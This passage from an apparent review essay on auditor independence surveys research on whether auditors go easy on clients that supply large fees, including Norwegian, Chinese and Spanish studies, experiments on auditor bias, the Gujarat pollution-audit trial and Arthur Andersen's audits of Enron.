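In *An empirical study of audit quality in China*, Wong also finds that auditors issued more modified opinions after regulators had sanctioned them, and that partnerships issued more than firms with limited liability. Both results fit the idea that auditors respond to what they personally stand to lose, but neither is conclusive. An auditor sanctioned after an unusually bad year would probably improve anyway, and accountants who trust their own work may be more willing to accept unlimited liability.

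### Norway, where lawsuits are rare

Investors in Norway have hardly ever taken auditors to court. Hope and Langli (2010), in *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, counted 40 court cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005. Only 12 concerned annual accounts or the audit report, and the auditor lost three of those. Norwegian auditors examined about 1.6 million sets of accounts between 1994 and 2004 alone. Hope and Langli also chose private companies, where an auditor's reputation is less at risk than at listed companies. They wanted to give leniency "its best chance of being detected".

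Hope and Langli's main sample contained 42,296 annual observations of moderately distressed companies from 1997 to 2002. About 8% received a going-concern opinion. That is some 3,400 warnings, compared with 224 in Reynolds and Francis's 2000 study. Hope and Langli tested whether companies with higher fees received fewer warnings, using both the actual fees and the part of the fee that a model of each company's size, complexity and risk could not explain. None of their 16 estimates showed fewer warnings for companies that paid more. Companies whose fees had risen also did not become less likely to receive a first warning. The result was the same when they kept only the 10% of clients that supplied the largest shares of their audit firms' fees.

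The data contain so many warnings that the result is unlikely to be due to a lack of observations. It counts against the simple account in which only the courts restrain auditors, but is still compatible with lawsuits causing extra strictness. Some estimates with actual fees showed more warnings for companies that paid more, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for more characteristics of the company and its auditor. Auditors in Norway therefore seem to have been neither more lenient nor stricter with important clients.

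The test is less likely to find leniency than it looks, because the main samples leave out companies that disappeared from the data within two years and the 5% with the highest estimated risk of bankruptcy. Hope and Langli had a good reason for this, since a client about to fail has no future fees to offer and a liquidator will examine the auditor's work. But most of the remaining companies survived, so a warning to them often turned out to be unnecessary. An auditor who kept quiet about a valuable client shortly before its collapse would not appear in these tests. Checks with broader samples gave the same result, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

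Private companies may also want less from their auditors. The managers of a listed company need outside investors to believe the reported profit. In a private company, the controlling owner is often close to the business, and the bank may be the only important outsider who reads the accounts. The average client in the sample paid its auditor about 45,000 kroner a year, or roughly $6,000, and the tenth of clients with the highest fees paid an average of only about $24,000. Fees this small give an auditor little reason to risk a career.

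Norway also has a regulator, which oversaw some 5,000 auditors and audit firms from 1994 to 2005. Each year it made an average of 113 on-site inspections and withdrew about seven licences. The fear of losing a licence may be enough to keep a partner independent without the threat of a lawsuit, particularly if insurance would cover most of the damages.

Hope and Langli suggest that professional ethics explain the result. They may be right, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure ethics. They also argue against the possibility that auditors are lenient to everyone, because nobody would then want an audit. This argument is weak for Norway, where the law required every limited company to have one. Better evidence against general leniency is that 62% of Norwegian companies that went bankrupt had received a going-concern opinion, compared with 40% to 50% in American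 studies.

### Oversight inside the company

In *Client importance and earnings management*, Sharma, Sharma and Ananthanarayanan (2011) studied a different restraint, the audit committee, in New Zealand. They used fees to measure each client's importance to its auditor's city office in 2004 and 2005. More important clients had larger discretionary accruals, especially those that raised earnings. The link was stronger at companies whose audit committees fell short of best practice, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that client importance threatens independence only where the committee is weak.

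This fits the theory that auditors gain from leniency when managers control their future fees and from honesty when owners do. It also resembles the American pattern, in which the few findings of leniency to important clients concern accruals rather than audit opinions. As in the American studies, though, auditors may charge more for difficult accounts, and a good audit committee could improve those accounts even if the auditor never felt any pressure. New Zealand also has few listed companies. A thesis on the same question, *The association between auditors' fees and earnings management in New Zealand*, had 224 annual observations, which makes it hard to compare strong and weak committees while adjusting for everything else.

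Yuen (2016), in *Client importance and audit quality in highly connected jurisdictions*, compared Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, which have close cultural and commercial ties but different legal systems. In all three, audit quality as measured by restatements was lower for more important clients, though other measures gave mixed results. The comparison is rough, because a common-law system like Hong Kong's does not guarantee that shareholders can easily sue an auditor. The similar restatement results are still hard to reconcile with the view that legal pressure alone explains when auditors are lenient, since the results should then differ between legal systems.

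### The partner who decides

A client can be important to one partner even if it matters little to a large firm. In an office with ten partners who each audit five equal clients, every client supplies 2% of the office's fees but 20% of its partner's. If one partner had only a single client, that client would still supply only about 2% of the office's fees, although the partner would depend on it entirely. Researchers who measure client importance by office would miss this dependence.

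Chinese evidence suggests that it matters whether client importance is measured for the office or for the individual auditor. In data from before 2001, Chen, Sun and Wu found fewer modified opinions for clients that were important to the individual auditor. They found the same for clients that were important to the office, but only when they left out the client's importance to the individual auditor, and even then the result depended on the statistical model and the sample. This pattern is consistent with pressure falling on the person who signs the report and the office-level measure picking it up indirectly.

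Individual auditors differ in how they treat accounts. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, an aggressive auditor in China may accept a return on assets up to 2.6 percentage points higher than a conservative one would. For a company with $100 million of assets, that is up to $2.6 million of profit. Some of these differences may be due to temperament or training, so they don't establish that money is the cause.

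In *Forced Audit Firm Change, Continued Partner‐Client Relationship, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Chen, Su and Wu (2011) studied Chinese companies that had to change audit firms. Those that managed their earnings more were more likely to follow their old partner to a new firm, which suggests that clients notice differences between partners. A partner with loyal clients can take business away from the firm, which makes it harder for the firm to discipline that partner.

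*Client importance and audit quality*, by Chen, Li and Chi, studies partners more directly. It uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally cannot see these corrections. By this measure, audit quality in China was lower for clients that mattered more to the partner. The measure also has a weakness, because important clients may employ better accountants and need fewer corrections.

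Elsewhere the partner-level evidence points in other directions. Hossain, Coulton and Wang found that clients supplying more of a partner's fees received stricter treatment. *Client importance and audit quality* (2025), a study of listed Spanish companies from 2010 to 2022, measured importance by fees at all three levels. For discretionary accruals, it found:

- **Partner:** no clear link with importance
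- **Office:** better quality for more important clients
- **Firm:** worse quality for more important clients

Modified opinions showed no clear link with client importance. The pattern for accruals is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the incentives, since the local office gains most from keeping a client while the whole firm bears the damage from a scandal. All three shares have the same client's fee as the numerator, so they tend to move together and their separate effects are hard to estimate. The office-level link also weakened after 2016, when European rules changed the content of the audit report. A theory based on these signs would be premature until other researchers find them too.

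How a partner is paid should affect how much a client's importance matters. In the earlier example of a 1,000-partner firm, sharing enough profit across the firm removed the partner's gain from leniency. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022), in *Audit-Firm Profitability*, argue similarly for British firms that because audit firms generally pay partners partly from firm-wide profits, a partner in a profitable firm depends less on any local client. Among 58 audit firms between 2008 and 2020, the more profitable firms issued more qualified opinions, and their clients managed earnings less and had fewer restatements. The link was generally stronger for influential clients.

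But the researchers did not observe individual partners' pay. A profitable firm can also hire better staff and buy better technology, and it has more to lose in a scandal. Each of these would produce much the same results, so the finding supports the collateral argument about as well as it supports the argument about pay.

The same data suggest that fees are a misleading measure of what an auditor stands to lose. The four largest firms earned more from larger, more complex clients, while smaller firms earned more from small private companies. A big client's share of fees may therefore understate its value to a large firm and overstate its value to a small one. Chen, Elemes and colleagues describe a study by Hoang, Jamal and Tan that came closer to measuring quasi-rents, using one large Canadian firm's internal figures on the profitability of each audit. It found no significant link between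 profitability and discretionary accruals or audit adjustments, but with only 60 clients from a single year, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Fees still to come

Almost all the studies so far use fees that the client has already paid or owes for the current year. But in DeAngelo's theory, an auditor is tempted by income it could still lose, so last year's fee matters only as a guide, and sometimes a poor one, to later fees.

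Suppose two clients each bring the auditor a quasi-rent of 5.45 a year, as in the earlier example, so that each is worth 60. One of them is also likely to start buying consulting next year, with a further quasi-rent of 20 a year. At 10% interest, that prospect is worth 200, which raises the auditor's stake in this client to 260. A researcher who compared current fees would treat the two clients as identical.

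An auditor may have little reason to please a client close to bankruptcy, even if the client has paid it a large fee. If the client has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, the quasi-rents after this year are worth about 4.5 instead of 54.55. Studies of going-concern opinions therefore look for fee dependence among clients that may have the least to offer in future fees, unless a clean opinion would itself keep the company alive.

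Blay and Geiger (2013), in *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, added later fees to the study of going-concern decisions. Geiger and colleagues list the paper among those that suggest auditors may compromise their independence when non-audit fees are high. Later fees are closer to DeAngelo's idea, but they create a serious reverse-causation problem, because a company that receives a clean report may survive to pay more.

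Suppose 200 companies are in equal trouble, and auditors issue warnings about 100 of them without considering fees. Lenders react to the warnings, so 30 of those companies fail, compared with 10 of the others. Each survivor pays a fee of 105 the next year. If failed companies are counted as paying nothing, the average fee that year is 73.5 for the companies with warnings and 94.5 for the rest. Clean opinions are therefore followed by higher average fees, as they would be if auditors had sold them.

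Leaving out the failed companies solves only part of the problem. An auditor may know that a struggling client is about to sign a large contract and rightly decide that it needs no warning. The client then recovers, grows and pays more for its next audit. In the data, this accurate judgment looks like leniency in return for future fees. Companies also often change auditors after a warning, so the auditor who gave it may receive no later fee.

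Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, reduced the problem by studying managed earnings instead of warnings, since most companies in such samples are not close to failing. They focused on American companies that, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, bought few non-audit services in one year and more in the next. An audit partner under pressure to increase sales could see such a client as an opportunity. These companies had more managed earnings in the year before their purchases rose, and the effect was strongest where management had powerful reasons to improve the figures.

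The study used two measures, discretionary accruals and classification shifting, in which a company moves ordinary costs into a category for unusual items. If a company with sales of 100 and ordinary costs of 90 relabels costs of 3 as a one-off expense, its core profit rises from 10 to 13 while its total profit stays the same. This would mislead investors who value the company by its core profit, but the accruals model would not detect the change. Because the measures are so different, agreement between them makes it less likely that an error in the accruals model explains the results.

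The result could also help explain why studies of past non-audit fees found so little. *Does selling non-audit services impair auditor independence?*, a later summary of the research, argues that potential new revenue is a greater threat to independence than existing revenue. If so, some of the clients with the most influence over their auditors bought almost no non-audit services at the time. Earlier researchers would have put these clients in the low-fee group and used them as the benchmark for a normal audit.

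Reverse causation is still possible, however. A company that reports inflated profits may find it easier to raise money and expand, and an expanding company needs more advice. As with past fees, a takeover could also explain both the unusual accounts and the consulting bill. The auditor could see in advance that the client had room to buy more, which partly answers these objections, but the client made the purchase after the audit. A stronger test would predict each client's future purchases using only what the auditor knew when it signed.

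A real link between fees and audit quality does not necessarily mean that clients buy leniency. A theory paper summarised by the European Accounting Association argues that companies can use non-audit work to motivate auditors to work harder. Causholli and colleagues instead blame partners' pay, and suggest that regulators look at arrangements that reward partners for raising revenue.

### Which restraint seems to matter

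| Study | Setting | Level of importance | Legal pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Sun and Wu | China, 1995–2000 | Individual auditor | Weak | Lenient |
| Chen, Sun and Wu | China, 2001–2004 | Individual auditor | Stronger | Strict |
| Hope and Langli | Norway, private companies | Client's fees; share of firm | Few lawsuits, active regulator | No difference |
| Sharma and colleagues | New Zealand, 2004–2005 | Office | Not compared | Lenient where audit committees were weak |
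| Yuen | Hong Kong, Taiwan, mainland China | Client's importance to its auditor | Three legal systems | Lenient by restatements, otherwise mixed |
| Chen, Li and Chi | China | Partner | Not compared | Lenient |
| *Client importance and audit quality* | Spain, 2010–2022 | Partner, office and firm | Not compared | Unclear, strict and lenient, by accruals |
| Causholli and colleagues | United States, before Sarbanes-Oxley | Future non-audit sales | Stronger than in Norway | Lenient |

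The table only partly supports the idea that lawsuits explain strictness. Auditors in China became stricter as legal pressure grew, but Norwegian auditors were not lenient without it, and American auditors seem to have been lenient despite it when they might win new consulting work. The results better fit a broader explanation, that auditors give way when a client has something valuable to offer and nobody with power over them is watching closely. A licensing body or a capable audit committee may provide this oversight as well as a court. Yuen's results from Hong Kong and Taiwan are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, unless oversight was weak there too. The evidence that auditors are stricter with important clients, rather than treating all clients equally, still comes mostly from one Chinese reform and from American results that later researchers often could not repeat.

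## Experiments on paid auditors

A company that pays its auditor unusually well may also be larger, riskier or better run than other companies, and nearly all the studies so far had to use statistics to rule out such differences. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns who faces the incentive. The groups then differ in other ways only by chance, so a consistent difference in their reports is evidence that the incentive caused it. The usual drawback is a lack of realism, since most experiments involve students, small payments and simplified tasks. A large trial in India avoided that problem, but its auditors measured pollution rather than profits.

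### Laboratory markets

Schatzberg and Sevcik (1994), in *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"*, ran 16 laboratory markets in which people traded for several periods. Some played auditors, who set their prices and chose whether to report truthfully, and others played audit buyers. The auditors differed in cost and quality, and an auditor and its existing client knew more than outsiders about how these would change.

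Low-balling was common. Auditors misreported only when the extra future profit exceeded the extra cost of misreporting. For example, if a false report cost 20 and brought 30 in later profits, the model predicted a false report. This supports DeAngelo's claim that future income from a client creates the temptation. It does not support her account of where that income comes from, because these markets had no outside cost of changing auditors, and the better information held by the existing auditor and client was enough to produce the income.

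The prices mostly did not match the model's exact predictions, so the theory was better at predicting how people would report than what they would charge. The researchers set the profits and penalties, so their markets show that people respond to the balance between the two, but cannot show which is larger in a real audit.

The choice in such games is also unusually clear. In *A reexamination of behavior in experimental audit markets*, by Schatzberg, Sevcik and colleagues, an auditor who saw a low outcome could report it truthfully or knowingly misreport it as high and profit at investors' expense. Real auditors more often have to judge an estimate that could reasonably be higher or lower. Mayhew, Schatzberg and Sevcik tested the effect of such uncertainty in 2001 and found that auditors with a reputation to protect stayed objective when the correct accounting was clear, but less so when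 it was uncertain. In DeAngelo's terms, uncertainty makes leniency harder to detect, so a lenient auditor puts less of its collateral at risk.

### Judging for the side that hired you

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave cases with no clear answer to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had an average of five years' experience. Nine later asked the researchers to exclude their answers.

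Each participant read five short cases. In one, a company buys an American football team for $200 million. The team's debts exceed its assets by $12 million and it loses about $5 million a year, but the company records the whole $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset it does not have to write down in yearly instalments. Half the participants read that the company had hired them as its auditor. The others read that an outside investor had hired them to appraise the company's accounts.

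Participants working for the company accepted its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference, 0.4 approvals per person over five cases, was statistically significant. Participants also stated what they thought the correct figures were. Those working for the company gave answers more favourable to it, but this difference could have been due to chance.

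The effect is small, but the treatment was also weak. No participant had a real client or fee to lose, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also all moved recently from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be careful. On the other hand, someone appraising accounts for an investor may reasonably apply a stricter standard than an auditor, who only has to decide whether the accounts follow the rules, so part of the difference may reflect how the participants understood the job rather than bias.

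In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had 112 members of the public negotiate the sale of an invented company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side openly, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They were told to make this estimate as impartial as possible and were offered a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million.

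The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had been assigned to their roles at random, so the role must account for nearly all of the $7.8 million difference. The agents knew their role had some influence but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' value.

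The experiment also varied how the agents earned their money:

- **Fixed fee:** $9, whatever happened
- **Pay for performance:** $3 plus a share of their side's gain from the negotiation
- **Future business:** $3 plus up to $10 more, if the buyer or seller they worked for chose to award it

The third arrangement, in which agents had future business at stake, is the closest to fee dependence. These agents were less likely to simply endorse their side's valuation (17%, against about 50% of the others), and two thirds of the changes they suggested were towards a more extreme figure. However, the type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from favouring their side.

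Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to one side influenced private beliefs more than money did. The effect of accountability is well supported, but the experiment was too small to show that money had little effect. Its 56 agents were split among six combinations of role and pay, with about nine in each. By a rough calculation from the published averages, pay would have had to change the difference between the two sides by about $8 million, which is as large as the whole difference, for its effect to be statistically significant.

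In a third experiment, all the agents had a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew the person they worked for. Some never met that person, while others first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. The private estimates again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met the person seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' value, 57% accepted, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

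In the last two experiments, the agents had to argue for one side before giving an impartial view, and some may just have wanted to be consistent with what they had already told the others. Auditors are never supposed to argue for the client, although the experiments more closely resemble the position of an audit partner who has spent months winning the client's business or selling it advice. The professional auditors in the first experiment gave no separate private view, so the evidence that bias persists despite a reward for honesty comes only from members of the public.

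### Can penalties deter a bias that nobody notices?

If auditors do not notice their own bias, the threat of punishment may do little to reduce it. A penalty deters people who weigh it against what they would gain, but an auditor who sincerely believes that a doubtful estimate is fair has no reason to consider the penalty. The honesty condition in DeAngelo's theory assumes that the auditor weighs the penalty against the gain.

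Moore and colleagues describe how such a bias could arise. People who have argued for a position later remember the arguments in its favour more easily, without noticing that their memory is selective. Penalties are also distant and uncertain, while the auditor meets the client's managers every week and rarely meets an investor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction and use it to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein had gone further in 1997, arguing that it was psychologically impossible for auditors to remain objective under the existing arrangements.

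King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, objected that the experiments behind the 1997 claim did not resemble auditing because they left out the colleagues, audit firms and professional bodies whose opinion matters to an auditor. He designed a game with these features for 44 pairs of students. In every round, the student playing the manager steals 48%, 70% or 88% of an investor's money. At the same time, the student playing the auditor guesses the percentage. A higher guess leads to a more expensive audit that is more likely to catch the theft. If the audit misses it, the auditor may have to pay damages, which rise with the amount stolen. As in real audits, the auditor learns about the damages only much later.

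King varied two things. In half the pairs, the manager could send the auditor non-binding promises and could build a good record in practice rounds, where stealing less cost the manager nothing. Separately, half the auditors wore name tags, took a quiz together and knew that the one with the highest damages would be identified to the others. The table shows how often auditors trusted the manager, by guessing the lowest level of theft, and how often managers chose the highest level.

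| Contact with the manager | Pressure from other auditors | Auditor trusts | Manager steals the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 42% | 46% |
| Promises and practice rounds | Weak | 68% | 62% |
| None | Strong | 31% | 34% |
| Promises and practice rounds | Strong | 48% | 51% |

Contact with the manager made auditors more trusting, and managers exploited that trust. Pressure from other auditors reduced trust from 68% to 48%, close to the 42% in the basic game. King concluded that group pressure neutralises the bias, and that audit firms should therefore encourage strong bonds within their teams.

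The table supports a weaker conclusion, because contact with the manager still raised trust from 31% to 48% among auditors under strong group pressure. The pressure made auditors more suspicious in general, which offset the effect of the promises but did not remove it. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because King's roughly 200 decisions in each setting came from only 11 pairs. The auditors may have been gullible or hoping to save on a costly audit, but they were not trying to keep a client, since the manager paid them a flat fee and could not dismiss them.

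Repetition with feedback did help. When the auditors finally learned what their managers had been doing, trust in the most trusting group fell from 68% to 47%. Real auditors rarely get this kind of feedback, since many lenient decisions are never discovered.

Moore and colleagues accept that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud, and call this perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real audits. But they doubt that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation would happen to offset pressure from clients exactly. This doubt is reasonable, but imperfect deterrence can still be useful. American auditors gave fewer going-concern opinions after Congress made them harder to sue, and Chinese auditors became stricter with important clients after regulators gained power. Both changes would be hard to explain if penalties had no effect on bias.

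Penalties can also limit the effect of bias in partners who believe they are objective, because a firm that expects to pay for its partners' mistakes has a reason to give each audit a second reviewer who has never met the client. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to give a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. The psychological research therefore seems a better argument for changing who reviews auditors, and whom they answer to, than for abandoning penalties.

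### The pollution audits of Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

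In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit system unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors apparently saved the difference by not taking all the measurements, so unlike auditors who low-ball, they did not need to recover a loss in later years.

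The trial covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. By lot, 240 kept the old system and 233 moved to a new one for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- **Checking:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
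- **Bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. For airborne dust and soot, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An unconscious tendency to see the client's side would hardly produce so many readings just below the limit, so most of these auditors must have known that they were making numbers up.

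| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | Down 23 percentage points, or about 80% |
| Reported pollution compared with repeat measurements | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.21 of this gap removed |
| Actual pollution, all types | – | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Actual water pollution | – | Down 0.30, on the border of significance |
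| Actual air pollution | – | Down 0.05, not significant |
| Readings truly within the limit | 57% | Up 3 percentage points, not significant |

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports for different factories. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system. More honest firms joining the scheme therefore does not fully explain the improvement. A firm with several teams might have sent its best one to the factories where engineers could check the work, but that would also be a response to the incentives.

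Auditors under the new system still reported some false readings. They placed 39% of dust and soot readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had a record of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a summary by the four economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution combined. This figure can mislead because the trial found no clear fall in air pollution on its own.

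The dirtiest factories accounted for the improvement, so hardly any more factories came within the limit. Honest reports changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It took severe action, such as cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

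### Which change made the difference?

Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers would have needed 16 groups to test the changes in every combination, with only about 30 factories in each. They judged the sample too small to test the changes separately.

They also had reasons to expect some of the changes to fail on their own. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with some checking. An assigned auditor on the old fee could not afford to do the work.

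All three changes make the honesty condition easier to meet. Assignment removes most of what an auditor could lose by being honest, because the factory cannot dismiss the auditor. Checks make leniency more likely to be discovered, and the higher fee means an auditor loses more if the regulator then excludes it. The trial shows only the combined effect of the three changes.

At the start of the second year, when the bonus took effect, reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This timing suggests that the bonus may have changed what auditors reported. But the researchers also introduced the bonus formula by showing auditors how it scored their first-year reports. Some auditors may have responded to learning that someone was actually checking their figures, and might have improved without the extra money.

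Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, where factories still chose and paid their auditors. If this result is right, the fear of checks can improve reports even when the client pays the auditor.

Gujarat later adopted a version of the reform in which factories pay for audits but do not choose the auditor. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, and factories pay a fixed price, so they can no longer use payment to reward or punish the auditor. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. The design seems a sensible application of the theory, but the trial tested only payment from a central pool.

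### From factories to company accounts

A pollution reading is much easier to check than a set of accounts, because another team can visit the same chimney two weeks later and measure the same thing. Nobody can measure the true value of a football team's goodwill this way, and a second accountant who disagrees with the first may be no closer to the truth. Random checks of financial audits can show whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but often not whether the auditor's final judgement was right.

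Random assignment would also cost more, because every change of auditor adds start-up costs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where these costs are high. They also note that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but they do not think reputation is enough without regulation.

Gujarat's auditors were probably far less honest at the outset than the auditors of listed American companies, so a similar reform in the United States would have less to correct. The trial still shows that licensing rules and a limit on how many years an auditor can serve one client can fail almost completely where nobody checks the reports.

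None of these experiments varied client importance. The Gujarat trial compared auditors who depended on the factory for their fee with auditors who did not, so it tested whether the client's control over hiring and pay matters. It did not test whether an auditor is more lenient to a factory that supplies half of its income than to one that supplies a tenth. A study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, comes closer to this question, though it is not an experiment. It compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

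## The Enron case and the legal limits on fee dependence

Researchers almost never see what an audit firm's partners say to each other about a valuable client. Enron is an exception because congressional investigators obtained internal e-mails from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The case shows how a client can matter little to a firm as a whole but a great deal to one of its offices. Most legal limits on fee dependence apply only to the firm as a whole.

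### Andersen's stake in Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, used partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In October 2001 it announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. More than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and $70 billion of wealth disappeared, according to the chairman's opening statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing.

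For 2000, Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's worldwide income was more than $8 billion, so Enron supplied about 0.6% of it. The Houston office depended on Enron far more. Healy and Palepu, in *The Fall of Enron* (2003), put Enron's audit fee at about 27% of what that office earned from auditing listed companies. In the earlier table of safe shares, 0.6% is safe under all five sets of assumptions and 27% is safe under only one.

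In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An accountant wrote in an e-mail summary that they had discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from the partnership, according to Fox News (2015). The partners also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks. Andersen later described the meeting as a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*.

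That description may be accurate, and an audit firm has to know what its clients pay. The e-mail does not record anyone offering leniency in return for fees. But the partners expected the fees to almost double, so future fees made up much of what Andersen stood to lose. As the research on future fees suggests, the temptation to be lenient was greater than the current fee alone would indicate.

Andersen also had an internal safeguard, a group of technical experts who advised audit teams on difficult accounting. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's treatment of some of the partnership deals. The Houston team did not follow all of his advice, and in March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron matters. I find this more telling than the February meeting, because a second reviewer protects investors only if the client has no say in who the reviewer is.

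Fees may be only part of the explanation. An investigation by Enron's board, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2002) printed with its hearings, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the disputed partnerships. The auditors were therefore checking transactions that their firm had helped to design, and might have defended them even if Enron had been a minor client. Andersen's chief executive also told Congress that Enron had withheld information from the auditors about one partnership.

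### Why the other clients did not protect investors

DeAngelo's collateral argument predicts that a firm like Andersen would not risk its reputation for one client. The honesty condition gives a rough estimate of how strong this deterrent should have been. Suppose that quasi-rents are proportional to fees, that an honest report had a 50% chance of losing Enron as a client, and that Andersen would lose all its other clients if its leniency were exposed, as it eventually did. Leniency would then have been profitable for the firm as a whole only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.3%. For Houston partners who cared only about the audit fees from their own office's listed clients, it would have been profitable at any chance below about 18%.

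The firm as a whole had strong reason to be strict, and it had recently faced the consequences of failed audits at another client, Waste Management. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011) recounts that the SEC accused the firm of issuing false and misleading reports on Waste Management's 1992–1996 accounts and obtained a permanent injunction against further violations. Perhaps the partners closest to Enron thought mostly about their own office, or sincerely believed that the accounts were defensible, but in either case the firm's $8 billion of income from other clients did not prevent the failure.

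### Andersen's other clients in Houston

If Enron's fees explain the leniency, Andersen's smaller Houston clients should have received normal audits. *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News* (Krishnan, 2005) compares them with Houston companies audited by the other large firms. Andersen's clients were slower to include bad news about future cash flows in their earnings. Careful accounting recognises likely losses early, so the delay is a sign of weaker audits.

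This makes it more likely that something was wrong in the office, but less clear that one client's importance was the cause. The partners may have been lenient with all their clients, or Enron may have taken up their best staff. Companies that wanted an easy audit may also have chosen Andersen.

In the three days after Andersen admitted on 10 January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, its other clients lost more than $10 billion in market value. Shares of its Houston clients fell further than the rest, as if investors thought the problem was partly local. Chaney and Philipich attributed the losses to Andersen's damaged reputation. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* objects that they did not control for other bad news on those days. This matters especially for the Houston clients, because many companies there are in the energy business and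 could have fallen together regardless of who audited them.

The Enron case shows that an important client can get a critic removed and keep its auditor's approval for accounts that later prove badly wrong. It is almost no evidence of how often this happens. Andersen audited some 2,300 listed companies, and investigators read the e-mails about Enron because it failed. Nobody similarly searched offices where an equally important client received an honest report. The mostly null results from local offices do not contradict the Enron case, since a few such cases would barely change an average.

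### The limits now in force

Rule-makers outside the United States have limited the share of an audit firm's fees that can come from one client. The rules are strictest for public-interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

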